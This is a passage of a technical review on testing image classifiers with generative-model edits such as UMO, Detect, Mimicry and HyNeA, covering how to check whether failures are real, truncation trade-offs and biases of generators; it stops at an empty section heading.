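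UMO can also be used on models other than classifiers. For a model that outlines cars in photographs, the objective is to make each pixel's second most likely class the most likely one. UMO's top descriptions for that model were dirt roads, roadworks and snow-covered roads. For a model that locates points on faces, they were beards, old age and missing teeth.

### Detect: one channel at a time

UMO's edit vector can change many channels at once. Detect, from Chen and colleagues, changes one channel per test, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. This is the method that exposed the weaknesses of the two eyeglasses classifiers. It has five main steps:

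1. Generate a face and calculate how strongly each style value affects the classifier's raw score.
2. Keep the most sensitive channels: 15 in each early or middle layer and 5 in each of the finest layers.
3. Change each of these channels separately by a fixed amount, in the direction that should reduce the classifier's confidence.
4. Keep the channels that change the score substantially.
5. Ask a vision-language model whether each remaining channel changes anything relevant to the task.

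Detect calculates sensitivity with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 10 slightly different versions of the style values and took 5.8 seconds per run. If a tester can't access the model's gradients, Detect can instead change all 9,088 channels one by one and measure the effect. This took 140 seconds, and the channels it found lowered the score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.58 for those found with SmoothGrad.

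In the last step, the vision-language model receives the original picture, the edited picture and a map of the differences. For the eyeglasses classifier, it must answer whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. The majority answer over several faces determines whether the channel is classed as relevant.

Detect then applies one of two oracles. If the channel is irrelevant, a large shift in the score counts as a robustness failure. If the channel is relevant, a change in the classifier's prediction may be correct. Detect then adjusts the edit until it just crosses the decision boundary, and the vision-language model labels the resulting picture again.

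The threshold of 40% of the original raw score doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. A fall from 10 to 6 meets the threshold but lowers the probability of glasses only from 99.995% to 99.75%. A fall from 1 to 0.6 also meets it and lowers the probability from 73% to 65%. The predicted label is still "glasses" in both cases, so a report should give the number of changed labels as well as the number of large shifts.

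### Detect compared with Mimicry

Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, a test generator that mixes the W codes of images from different classes. For some tasks they used Detect\*, a simpler version that skips the relevance judgments and tries every sensitive channel. A smaller boundary distance means the test is closer to the point where the model changes its answer.

| Task | Method | Time | Mimicry's time | Boundary distance | Mimicry's boundary distance |
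|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Detect | 1.3 s | 96.8 s | 0.035 | 2.996 |
| Gender | Detect | 1.3 s | 96.3 s | 2.442 | 1.867 |
| Gender | Detect\* | 3.8 s | 96.3 s | 0.566 | 1.867 |
| Cars | Detect\* | 3.2 s | 51.0 s | 0.644 | 0.259 |
| Dog breeds | Detect\* | 3.7 s | 12.3 s | 0.457 | 0.422 |

Detect was faster on every task. The 1.3 seconds probably excludes some of the work, because the sensitivity analysis alone took longer in the earlier measurement. Even with the full 5.8 seconds added, Detect is more than ten times as fast as Mimicry on eyeglasses. Its images also stayed closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.73 compared with Mimicry's 0.42.

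Detect got much closer to the decision boundary than Mimicry did on eyeglasses, but Mimicry got closer on cars, and there was no clear difference on dog breeds. When restricted to relevant channels, Detect ended up further from the boundary than Mimicry on gender. A single channel can add or remove glasses, but gender involves many features at once. The car detector may also need larger changes than one channel can make.

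### What the relevance ratio measures

The relevance ratio is the share of influential channels that are relevant to the task. On eyeglasses, it was 0.65 for the ResNet-50 and 0.41 for the SWAG vision transformer, although both had test accuracies above 99%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies more on spurious features. The counts behind the ratios are:

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG transformer |
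|---|---|---|
| Edited images with a large score shift | 548 | 524 |
| Images kept for the analysis | 415 | 168 |
| Kept images: relevant / spurious | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
| Channels kept for the analysis | 94 | 60 |
| Channels: relevant / spurious | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The analysis included only channels that affected more than one image. This excluded about a quarter of the ResNet's cases but two-thirds of the transformer's, so the transformer's ratio is based on a minority of the edits that influenced that model.

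The channel counts are also inconsistent. The ResNet has 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, 104 in total, but only 94 were kept. The transformer has 95 in total, but only 60 were kept, so at least 35 of its channels must appear in both groups, even though the majority vote is supposed to put each channel in one. One possible explanation is that a channel changes the glasses on some faces and only the shading on others.

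Counting images avoids this problem. The relevant share is then 79% for the ResNet and 33% for the transformer, which supports the same ranking more strongly.

The ratio is sensitive to errors by the vision-language model. If that model had mislabelled 10 of the ResNet's channels as relevant and 10 of the transformer's as spurious, the corrected ratios would be 0.56 for the ResNet and 0.52 for the transformer. The vision-language models also did worse at judging relevance than at judging whether a face was wearing glasses.

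Frame style was among the ResNet's top spurious features because changing the frames doesn't add or remove glasses. Calling it spurious can still be misleading, because thin frames are harder to see than thick ones and some loss of confidence with thin frames is reasonable.

Chen and colleagues tested only one convolutional network and one transformer, and they trained them differently, fine-tuning the whole ResNet but keeping most of the transformer fixed. The results are therefore better evidence about these two classifiers than about convolutional networks and transformers in general. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Chen's team didn't plant a known bias, so there is no estimate of how often Detect misses a weakness or reports a false one.

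To compare two models, a tester can apply every direction found on either model to both. Otherwise each model gets a different test, and a higher failure rate for one may only mean that the search for that model worked better.

### Does training on the failures fix them?

Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated tests. Accuracy on a separate set of generated tests rose from 0.935 to 1.000, while accuracy on ordinary photographs from CelebA stayed at 0.997.

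The rise to 1.000 doesn't show that the classifier became less sensitive to lighting or eyebrows. The training and test pictures came from the same generator and search, and the same vision-language model labeled them, so the classifier could have learned something peculiar to those pictures. The test set also contained pictures that the vision-language model had relabeled, which Detect does only for relevant features.

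Wang and colleagues report an even larger improvement. They repeatedly ran UMO and added the resulting images to the training data of an age classifier. Before retraining, UMO could change the classifier's prediction on every test image. Afterwards, the prediction stayed the same on 96% of them, and accuracy on CelebA fell only from 86.7% to 86.2%. But they used UMO both to generate the training images and to test the retrained classifier, so a different search might still change its predictions.

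Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use a more independent test. Their method, DiDAE, combines a fixed list of directions with guidance from the tested classifier. It encodes each image as a vector z with a large pretrained network such as CLIP. The directions v can come from labels or from singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation without labels. DiDAE then trains a linear copy of the classifier, with weights w, and moves z along each direction by

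−2(w · z)/(w · v)

This exactly reverses the copy's score. For example, if w · z is 1 and w · v is 0.5, the step is −4 and the new score is 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1. If w · v is only 0.01, the step is −200, which could take the code far outside the range where the decoder makes realistic pictures. A diffusion model turns the edited code back into an image. Because the formula requires no search, DiDAE produced about 12 faces per second, while the fastest earlier method in the comparison produced about one.

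To repair a classifier, a person or an automatic labeler checks whether an edit changed the attribute that the classifier should use. If it didn't, the edited picture goes into the training data with the original label.

Bender and Morik trained a blond-hair classifier on CelebA photographs in which gender predicted hair color 98% of the time. They tested it on 1,000 separate images, balanced by gender and hair color. Retraining raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 74.3% to 78.3%. DFR, a method that requires labels for the spurious attribute, reached 77.5%. The difference of 0.8 points is about eight images, so the two methods performed about equally well.

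The improvement was much larger on a synthetic task in which the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square and ignore the background. Labeled directions raised accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9%, closing 83% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Directions found without labels closed 76%. However, the network that encoded these images had already learned from labels for the square's position, its brightness and the background, which made the unlabeled search much easier than it would be on ordinary photographs.

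## When is a failure the fault of the generator rather than the model under test?

A changed answer counts against the model under test only if the edited picture is a fair test. A lighting test of the eyeglasses classifier can mislead in four ways:

1. The edit changes the true label. The glasses disappear as the light changes, so the classifier is right to change its answer.
2. The edit produces an artifact, such as a smear across the eyes that no camera would record.
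3. The edit changes a second attribute, and that attribute is the real cause. The face gets older as it gets brighter, and the classifier reacts to the wrinkles.
4. The generator can't make the cases that matter in use. If it never produces faces lit from below by a phone screen, the classifier can pass the test and still fail on them.

Edits that change the true label or introduce artifacts make the classifier look worse than it is, while cases missing from the generator's output can make it look better. When an edit also changes a second attribute, it leads the tester to the wrong explanation for the failure.

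Whether an edit is fair also depends on the task. Pérez and colleagues allowed edits that add or remove eyeglasses. These are fair for a face recognizer but change the correct answer for an eyeglasses classifier.

### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose a tester edits 100 pictures of faces with glasses and the classifier changes its answer on 30 of them. The apparent failure rate is 30%. On inspecting those 30, the tester finds that the glasses have disappeared in 12 and that another 8 contain artifacts. That leaves 10 real failures among 80 valid images, or 12.5%.

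This assumes that the other 70 pictures are valid, so the tester should check those too. If 10 of them contain artifacts, excluding them changes the rate to 10 out of 70, or 14.3%. If the glasses have disappeared in some of them and the classifier still answers "glasses", the constant-answer rule has recorded errors as passes. The tester should report these errors separately, because they don't show sensitivity to light.

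With 10 failures among 80 separate faces, the corrected rate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 7% to 22%.

### How often do edits change the label?

Published studies suggest that real tests can need larger corrections than this one. Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five programs that generate pictures intended to fool a classifier (*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*). The pictures showed handwritten digits, house numbers or ImageNet objects, and every one had changed the classifier's answer. Riccio and Tonella then asked 220 people to classify the pictures, with two people per picture.

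Two of the programs edit inside a generative model. Sinvad adds a random number to one element of the latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's first layers. A third, DLFuzz, adds slight noise to the pixels:

| Program | Pictures | Recognizable to people | Recognizable pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | Handwritten digits | 100% | 58% |
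| Sinvad | House numbers | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad | ImageNet | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Handwritten digits | 99% | 54% |
| Feature Perturbations | House numbers | 81% | 46% |
| Feature Perturbations | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| DLFuzz | Handwritten digits | 100% | 99% |
| DLFuzz | House numbers | 96% | 50% |
| DLFuzz | ImageNet | 100% | 95% |

Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, but most no longer showed the digit 5 they started from. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. The ImageNet figures are much less certain, since each program made only 20 ImageNet images.

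DLFuzz's result for house numbers is odd because slight noise is unlikely to have turned half of the 5s into other digits. Some of the loss probably reflects how hard these small photographs are to read, and a control group of unedited pictures would have shown how much.

Searching for edits that change the classifier's answer also tends to select edits that change the true label. Suppose that 5 of every 100 edits change the true label, and the classifier's answer changes correctly each time. If the classifier also fails on 20% of the other 95 pictures, about a fifth of the changed answers are false alarms. If it fails on only 1% of them, the share rises to 84%. Riccio and Tonella mention a similar pattern in an earlier experiment of theirs, where tests that fooled a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than tests that fooled a poor one.

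Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 assessors. Their search made random changes to latent codes and kept those that brought the classifier closer to an error. These are the results for the larger of two step sizes:

| Pictures | Generator | Changed the answer | Recognizable | Kept the label | Real failures |
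|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| Teddy bears | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
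| Pizzas | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| Pizzas | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

In eight of the ten rows, fewer than half of the apparent failures were real. The last column is slightly pessimistic, because pictures on which the two assessors disagreed seem to remain in the total. (The paper's text credits diffusion with preserving 32 times as many CIFAR-10 labels as the GAN. The counts are 37 and 5, so 32 is the difference.)

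Neither study edited along a direction that someone had inspected first. A lighting direction that a tester has tried on 50 faces should change far fewer labels than a random change to the latent code, but it could still easily remove small details such as glasses. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to alter test photographs, found that only 1 of 300 ImageNet pictures no longer matched its label. But in driving scenes, the edits preserved the pedestrians in only 11 of the 13 cases on which the assessors agreed.

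### Can software do the checking?

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each reconstructs the picture with a VAE and rejects it if the reconstruction is poor. The validators accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including four Sinvad pictures that both assessors had rejected as meaningless. They also don't check labels, so they accept a picture labelled 5 that has become a convincing 3.

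A vision-language model can check labels, as in the relabeling step of Chen and colleagues' method, Detect, but its mistakes then affect the failure rate. A sensible compromise is to have software sort the pictures and people check all the apparent failures and a random sample of the passes.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses separate human scores for label preservation, realism and ambiguity (the share of pictures marked "unsure"). Separate scores are useful because an unrealistic picture needs a smaller edit or a better generator, whereas a changed label may need a different direction.

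### Truncation and rare cases

One way to reduce artifacts is to keep latent codes close to the average, where the generator has had the most practice. This is called truncation. If w̄ is the average code in W, truncation replaces each code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where ψ is between 0 and 1. A ψ of 1 changes nothing, and a ψ of 0.6 moves every code 40% of the way to the average.

Truncation makes rare cases much rarer. If an attribute follows a bell curve along one direction, 4.6% of faces lie more than two standard deviations from the average. With a ψ of 0.6, a face has to start more than 3.3 standard deviations out to end up beyond two, and fewer than 0.1% of faces start that far out.

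Truncation can also weaken the edit. If the tester truncates the code after adding αn, the edit shrinks to ψαn. At ψ = 0.6, a lighting edit of 2.5 has the effect of an edit of 1.5, and the classifier looks more robust than it is. Truncating before editing avoids this.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the trade-off with StyleGAN2 generators. They mixed each code with one from another class until the classifier changed its answer, and stopped after 25 such pictures per setting. Two annotators then judged whether each picture was still a valid example of its original class, a question that covers both artifacts and changed labels. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between the valid pictures, and the last column divides the valid failures by the number of starting codes:

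| Pictures | ψ | Valid, out of 25 | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 3.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.8 |
| Clothing | 1.0 | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
| Clothing | 0.6 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 1.0 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
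| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.5 | 16 | 0.338 | 13.5 |

Moderate truncation clearly helped on digits, where the number of valid images rose from 11 to 20. The rise from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance, and clothing had little room to improve. Diversity fell on all three datasets at a ψ of 0.6.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each code, and only as far as necessary. On digits, this found 9.3 valid failures per 100 codes with a diversity of 0.252, better on both measures than any fixed ψ. On CIFAR-10, it did about as well as no truncation.

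A test can yield more failures without covering more kinds of failure. With a low ψ, a tester may repeatedly find the same weakness in ordinary faces and never reach an unusual face. Running the test at both ψ = 0.6 and ψ = 1 is therefore worthwhile, with extra human checking at ψ = 1.

Another approach treats image quality as an attribute. Shen and colleagues labeled 4,000 bad pictures from a face generator and fitted a direction that separates them from good ones. Moving towards the good side repaired the faces in their examples. A tester could use such a direction to flag edits that drift towards the bad side, or remove its component from the lighting direction.

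### Subtracting one direction from another

InterFaceGAN's subtraction formula is the usual way to remove an unwanted attribute from a direction. Suppose that a code has two numbers, that n = (0.8, 0.6) changes the lighting but also ages the face, and that m = (1, 0) changes age. The dot product n · m is 0.8, so the part of n that points along m is 0.8m. Removing it gives

n − (n · m)m = (0.8, 0.6) − (0.8, 0) = (0, 0.6)

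Dividing by the length, 0.6, gives (0, 1), which is perpendicular to m.

An edit of strength 1 along n moved the second number by 0.6. After rescaling, an edit of strength 1 along the new direction moves it by 1, so the tester has to set the budget again.

Protecting two attributes one at a time can fail because the second correction can undo the first. Suppose m₁ = (1, 0, 0), m₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the lighting direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is already perpendicular to m₁. Subtracting the part along m₂ leaves (−0.288, 0.216, 0.8), which is no longer perpendicular to m₁. Shen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the part of a direction that lies in the plane containing both m₁ and m₂. In this example, that leaves (0, 0, 1) after rescaling.

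Even so, perpendicular directions may not produce independent changes in the picture. Shen and colleagues assume that an attribute's score rises in proportion to the distance moved along its direction. If so, moving at right angles to the age direction m does not change age. But suppose apparent age is x₁ + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the code. Near x₂ = 0, age depends almost entirely on x₁, so (1, 0) is a sensible age direction. Moving along the perpendicular direction (0, 1) from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 2 still raises the age by 4.

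SeFa's directions are perpendicular to each other, but its gender and age directions each changed both attributes when Shen and Zhou re-scored the edited faces. A tester who makes directions perpendicular by subtracting their overlap should therefore measure the other attributes again afterward.

### Having people label every picture

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, offer a stronger remedy. They accept that an edit may change other attributes, ask people what actually changed, and correct for it statistically. They tested two gender classifiers as follows:

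1. Generate 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, have people label them, and fit a direction to each attribute. These are supervised directions, with the overlaps between attributes subtracted.
2. Make 1,000 series of eight matched faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.
3. Ask five people to rate each face on each of eight scales, including age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake the picture looks.
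4. Discard faces that look fake or that fall between categories. This left 5,713 of the 8,000.
5. Treat the gender that people perceive as the correct answer, whatever the generator was supposed to produce.
6. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's errors from all the rated attributes.

The regression estimates how much each attribute changes the log odds of an error when the others stay the same. If a hair edit also adds makeup to some faces, the regression can separate the effects of hair and makeup, because other faces have one without the other. It couldn't if hair and makeup always changed together.

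In all, the study used 520,000 ratings. At 1.2 cents each, that comes to about $6,200, and collecting them took about ten hours.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested the classifiers on real photographs, portraits of members of parliament, and both did much worse on dark-skinned women. In the matched series, skin color had a negligible effect on errors, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. They attribute the difference to the portraits, in which almost no light-skinned women have short hair. Because the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, the effect of hair length looked like an effect of skin color in the portraits.

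Dark-skinned women did get more of these errors in the portraits, but this finding concerns the cause of the errors and therefore how to fix them. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the training data needs more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas the portraits alone would suggest adding dark-skinned women. The finding comes from two research classifiers and one generator, which tended to produce white faces.

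The study also shows how a second attribute can hide a weakness. Longer hair barely affected errors on men, but the edit also often gave them beards, which may have offset the hair by making the faces easier to classify as male. The regression could partly adjust for facial hair because people had rated it. It couldn't correct for the earrings that the generator tended to add when it turned dark-skinned men into women, since those hadn't been rated.

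For face recognition, people have to judge whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) did this with 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces and 555,000 human annotations. This is much stronger evidence of identity than Pérez and colleagues had, since they limited the size of each edit by eye and assumed that the edited face still showed the same person.

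### Cases the generator leaves out

Human labels can't reveal what is missing from the pictures. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for omissions by comparing 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 real ones. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. A generator of church pictures produced too few people, cars and fences. It left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space with something plausible, so the pictures still looked good. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) repeats this finding.

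Better generators leave out fewer of the objects found in real photographs. For bedroom images, the difference between real and generated object statistics was 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, but StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. A tester can make the same comparison with attribute predictors before starting. If 3% of the real photographs show harsh side lighting and only 0.1% of the generated ones do, a low failure rate is little evidence that the model under test handles that lighting well.

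Generators can also omit objects during inversion. When Bau and colleagues reconstructed real photographs of churches, large human figures vanished. They searched for the activations of a middle layer instead of a latent code, which allows a wider range of images than the whole generator can produce. If the later layers can't draw the person from any activations, no latent code can reproduce the person either.

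A tester who inverts a real photograph should therefore run the classifier on the reconstruction before editing it. If the classifier gives different answers for the photograph and the reconstruction, the inversion caused the change, and the tester should leave the picture out of the lighting test. If the answers match, the tester still needs to check that the reconstruction still shows the glasses.

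Generated pictures can also differ from photographs in ways that people don't see, and Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that even subtle artifacts can affect a classifier. Testing the classifier on unedited generated faces shows whether it works on the generator's pictures in general, but misses artifacts that appear only as α grows. Le Coz and colleagues discarded codes far from the center of the latent space because image quality fell there. A useful control is to edit the same faces along random directions, changing the pictures about as much as the lighting edits do. If the classifier fails equally often on these, lighting probably isn't the problem.

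### What a second generator adds

When two generators point to the same weakness in a model, as in the cat-and-dog test by Wang and colleagues, a quirk of one generator is less likely to be the cause. Suppose each generator has a 10% chance of falsely implicating lighting through its own artifacts. If the artifacts are independent, both will do so 1% of the time.

But two generators trained on the same photographs can learn the same link between age and glasses and leave out the same rare conditions. If the false alarm comes from the photographs, the chance that both generators produce it could remain close to 10%. Agreement between generators is more convincing when they were trained on different collections and different people or models checked the results. Even then, it shows only that the failure isn't peculiar to one generator, not how often it will happen in use.

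UMO averages its attribute scores over the generators, so an attribute can rank highly because of its score on just one generator. Comparing the separate rankings for each generator shows whether they agree.

### Checking failures on real photographs

A tester can still treat a failure on an imperfect picture as a lead. If an eyeglasses classifier fails on a generated face in harsh side light, the tester can photograph 50 people wearing glasses, each with the lamp in several positions. Because the people, glasses and camera stay the same, a fall in accuracy under side light would be direct evidence of the weakness, even if the generated picture had a strange ear.

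This is a good reply when the aim is to find weaknesses. In the invented example, 20 of the 30 apparent failures were false, but checking 30 leads takes far less work than photographing every condition that might matter. The reply doesn't justify using the 30% as an estimate of the failure rate, and it doesn't help with conditions the generator never produced, since the tester has no leads for those.

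## How do latent directions compare with other ways of varying images?

A tester can also vary images by mixing the codes of two pictures, rewriting a caption, adapting a diffusion model to a single picture, or raising the brightness. These methods differ in whether the tester can name the change, whether the tester can set its size, whether the method can reveal an attribute that nobody listed, and what resources it requires.

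GANSpace and SeFa don't need a list of attributes in advance, because people name the directions after the search. The edit strength sets how much the image changes. The main drawback is the time people spend looking through the directions and checking the images.

### Moving towards another class

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present Mimicry, the method that Chen and colleagues later compared with Detect. Mimicry looks for pictures that leave a classifier undecided between two classes. It generates a picture, for example of a car, and finds the classifier's second most likely class, for example "truck". It then generates a truck and mixes the two codes:

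w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁

Here w₀ is the car's code, w₁ is the truck's, and each StyleGAN layer has its own κ. A search algorithm adjusts these weights to reduce

|p₀ − p₁| / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the classifier's probabilities for the two classes. The value is 0.89 if the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, and 0.05 if they are 0.50 and 0.45. A second objective favors mixtures that differ from earlier ones.

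The formula can be rewritten as w₀ + (1 − κ)(w₁ − w₀), so Mimicry also moves the code along a direction. But the direction depends on the pair of pictures and can only be described as "more like this truck". If the truck is in brighter light, the mixture can change the lighting along with the vehicle.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad, which makes random changes to a VAE's latent code. On ImageNet, the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two in 7% of Mimicry's tests and 59% of Sinvad's, so Mimicry stayed much closer to the target boundary. Mimicry was also slower, taking about 80 seconds for a search with 15,000 predictions on small images and 413 seconds on ImageNet, while Sinvad took less than 8 seconds.

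About 20 people per image collection then judged the resulting pictures. They saw the original class in 46% of judgments for handwritten digits, 24% for house numbers and 19% for ImageNet. Boundary pictures are meant to be somewhat ambiguous, since they lie between two classes. But on ImageNet, people saw one of those two classes in only 25% of judgments, although they recognized some class in 71%. The ImageNet classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people would confuse in ordinary photographs too.

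Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the search with a single step. They encode a real picture with a VQ-VAE, a type of VAE that builds its codes from a fixed list of learned entries. They also encode a picture from another class, which they call the anchor, and compute

z′ = z + (E/10)(z_anchor − z)

The default E is 3, which moves the code 30% of the way to the anchor. The VQ-VAE then replaces each part of z′ with the nearest entry on its list and decodes the result. This should keep the picture close to the kind the decoder learned to make. Many anchors give many directions from the same starting picture.

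Duan and colleagues report that their method found 6,284 failures for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 5,429 for Mimicry and 815 for Sinvad. Making and running 10,000 tests took 51 seconds with their method and 198 seconds with Mimicry. It isn't clear whether the failure counts are averages per starting picture or totals over all 100, so they are better evidence for the ranking than for a failure rate. For one digit classifier, the count is 2,875 in the main comparison but over 4,300 in a later experiment with the same E.

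A larger problem is that every changed answer counts as a failure, but nobody checked whether the altered images still fit their original labels. Duan and colleagues used the features of a pretrained network to measure how far each test image differed from its starting image. Their images differed less on average than Mimicry's (0.066 compared with 0.114 on ImageNet). A small difference doesn't establish that the label still applies, because one short stroke can turn a 5 into a 6 while leaving most of the image unchanged.

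### Covering combinations of latent values

CIT4DNN spreads its tests across the latent space instead of searching for a boundary. It divides a VAE's latent space into ranges and generates tests until they cover every combination of ranges for every set of t latent factors.

Suppose a code has 10 numbers and the tester divides each into 5 ranges. There are 9,765,625 complete combinations, far too many to try. If the tests only need to cover every combination of ranges for each pair of numbers (t = 2), there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in all. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen tests can cover them all, including rare combinations that random sampling seldom produces. However, someone has to look at the images to find out what each range of a latent number does.

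CIT4DNN runs two models on each picture and records a failure if they disagree. If the picture clearly shows one class, at least one model must be wrong, so the tester doesn't need a label. This check misses cases where both models make the same mistake, and if the picture is ambiguous, a disagreement doesn't clearly show that either model is wrong.

Duan and colleagues ran CIT4DNN and their own method, Latent Anchor, under this rule, with 10,000 tests each. CIT4DNN found 2,696 disagreements on clothing pictures and 2,463 on house numbers, while Latent Anchor found 4,726 and 4,991. Latent Anchor's disagreements also covered more pairs of classes. The comparison didn't measure coverage of latent combinations, which CIT4DNN is designed to provide.

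### The same search with three kinds of generator

Mimicry, Latent Anchor and CIT4DNN use different generators as well as different searches, so their results don't show how much the generator matters. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* separates the two by running the same random search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, from up to 100 codes each. With the larger of its two step sizes, the GAN found more real failures than the diffusion model on handwritten digits and house numbers. The smaller step gave a different ranking:

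| Pictures | Real failures: VAE | GAN | Diffusion | Time per picture: VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.3 ms | 0.7 ms | 961 ms |
| House numbers | 7 | 5 | 15 | 4 ms | 2 ms | 1,213 ms |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 ms | 2 ms | 1,903 ms |
| Teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 39 | 12 ms | 21 ms | 1,946 ms |
| Pizzas | 21 | 36 | 65 | 12 ms | 21 ms | 1,946 ms |

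Diffusion found the most on every collection, but it led by only one image on handwritten digits. The paper's advice that simpler generators are enough for simple images therefore depends on the step size.

The counts for teddy bears and pizzas are low because the classifier recognized only 14 of the VAE's 100 unedited teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas, which left the search with few usable starting points.

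Failures also took much longer to find with the diffusion model. Each round of the search generates 25 pictures. For teddy bears with the larger step, the search took about 26 rounds per starting code with the GAN and about 7 with the diffusion model. If the generators make pictures one at a time, this works out to about 50 seconds per real failure for the GAN and 10 minutes for the diffusion model.

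Training time can reverse this advantage. Maryam and colleagues list 15 days of training for the ImageNet GAN, but 30 minutes to fine-tune an existing diffusion model for the two classes they tested. A tester who already has a suitable GAN is better off using it, but one who would have to train it from scratch may finish sooner with diffusion.

### Adapting a diffusion model to one picture

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (January 2026, revised in July) describes HyNeA, which uses the tested model's gradients to reduce the number of attempts. HyNeA first generates an image with a diffusion model. It then freezes that model and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers. The weights connecting the copy to the model start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first.

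HyNeA trains the copy on this one picture. The loss is the pixel difference from the original picture plus a penalty that is lowest when the tested model gives a chosen wrong answer. Training stops when the answer changes, and the next picture needs its own training. Gradients must pass through the tested model and every denoising step, so the tester needs access to the model's internals and a lot of memory.

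The experiments compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the random search from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark:

| Model under test | Method | Answers changed | Predictions per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (WideResNet) | HyNeA | 100% | 25 | 94 s |
| | Mimicry | 82% | 2,498 | 109 s |
| | GIFTbench | 100% | 700 | 206 s |
| Face attribute classifier | HyNeA | 100% | 30 | 221 s |
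| | Mimicry | 1% | 2,673 | 52 s |
| | GIFTbench | 47% | 1,796 | 1,217 s |
| Object detector for driving | HyNeA | 100% | 6 | 113 s |
| | GIFTbench | 72% | 232 | 175 s |

HyNeA needed far fewer predictions than Mimicry, but each one takes a lot of computation, so HyNeA was only slightly faster on ImageNet. Mimicry ran with HyNeA's loss terms instead of its own objectives, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Mimicry also needs a generator that can produce a chosen target class, and the face generator had no such classes.

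Twenty people judged a sample of the ImageNet tests. In 79% of judgments, HyNeA's pictures still showed the original class, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. About a fifth of HyNeA's apparent failures may therefore be correct answers by the classifier, because the picture no longer shows the original class.

The 100% result on faces is much weaker evidence of a robustness problem. The paper describes HyNeA as making an attribute appear or disappear according to the tested model's output. If the glasses really disappear, the classifier's changed answer is correct. The human study didn't include faces, so it doesn't show whether they do. The edits also changed the classifier's answers for about 4 of the other 39 attributes (11%).

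HyNeA doesn't label its edits or provide a control for their strength. It can exploit an attribute that nobody listed, but the tester has to compare each pair of pictures to work out what changed. At 221 seconds each, tests for 1,000 faces would take about 61 hours, whereas a SeFa direction for lighting can be applied to all 1,000 faces as soon as someone has found it.

### Starting from words

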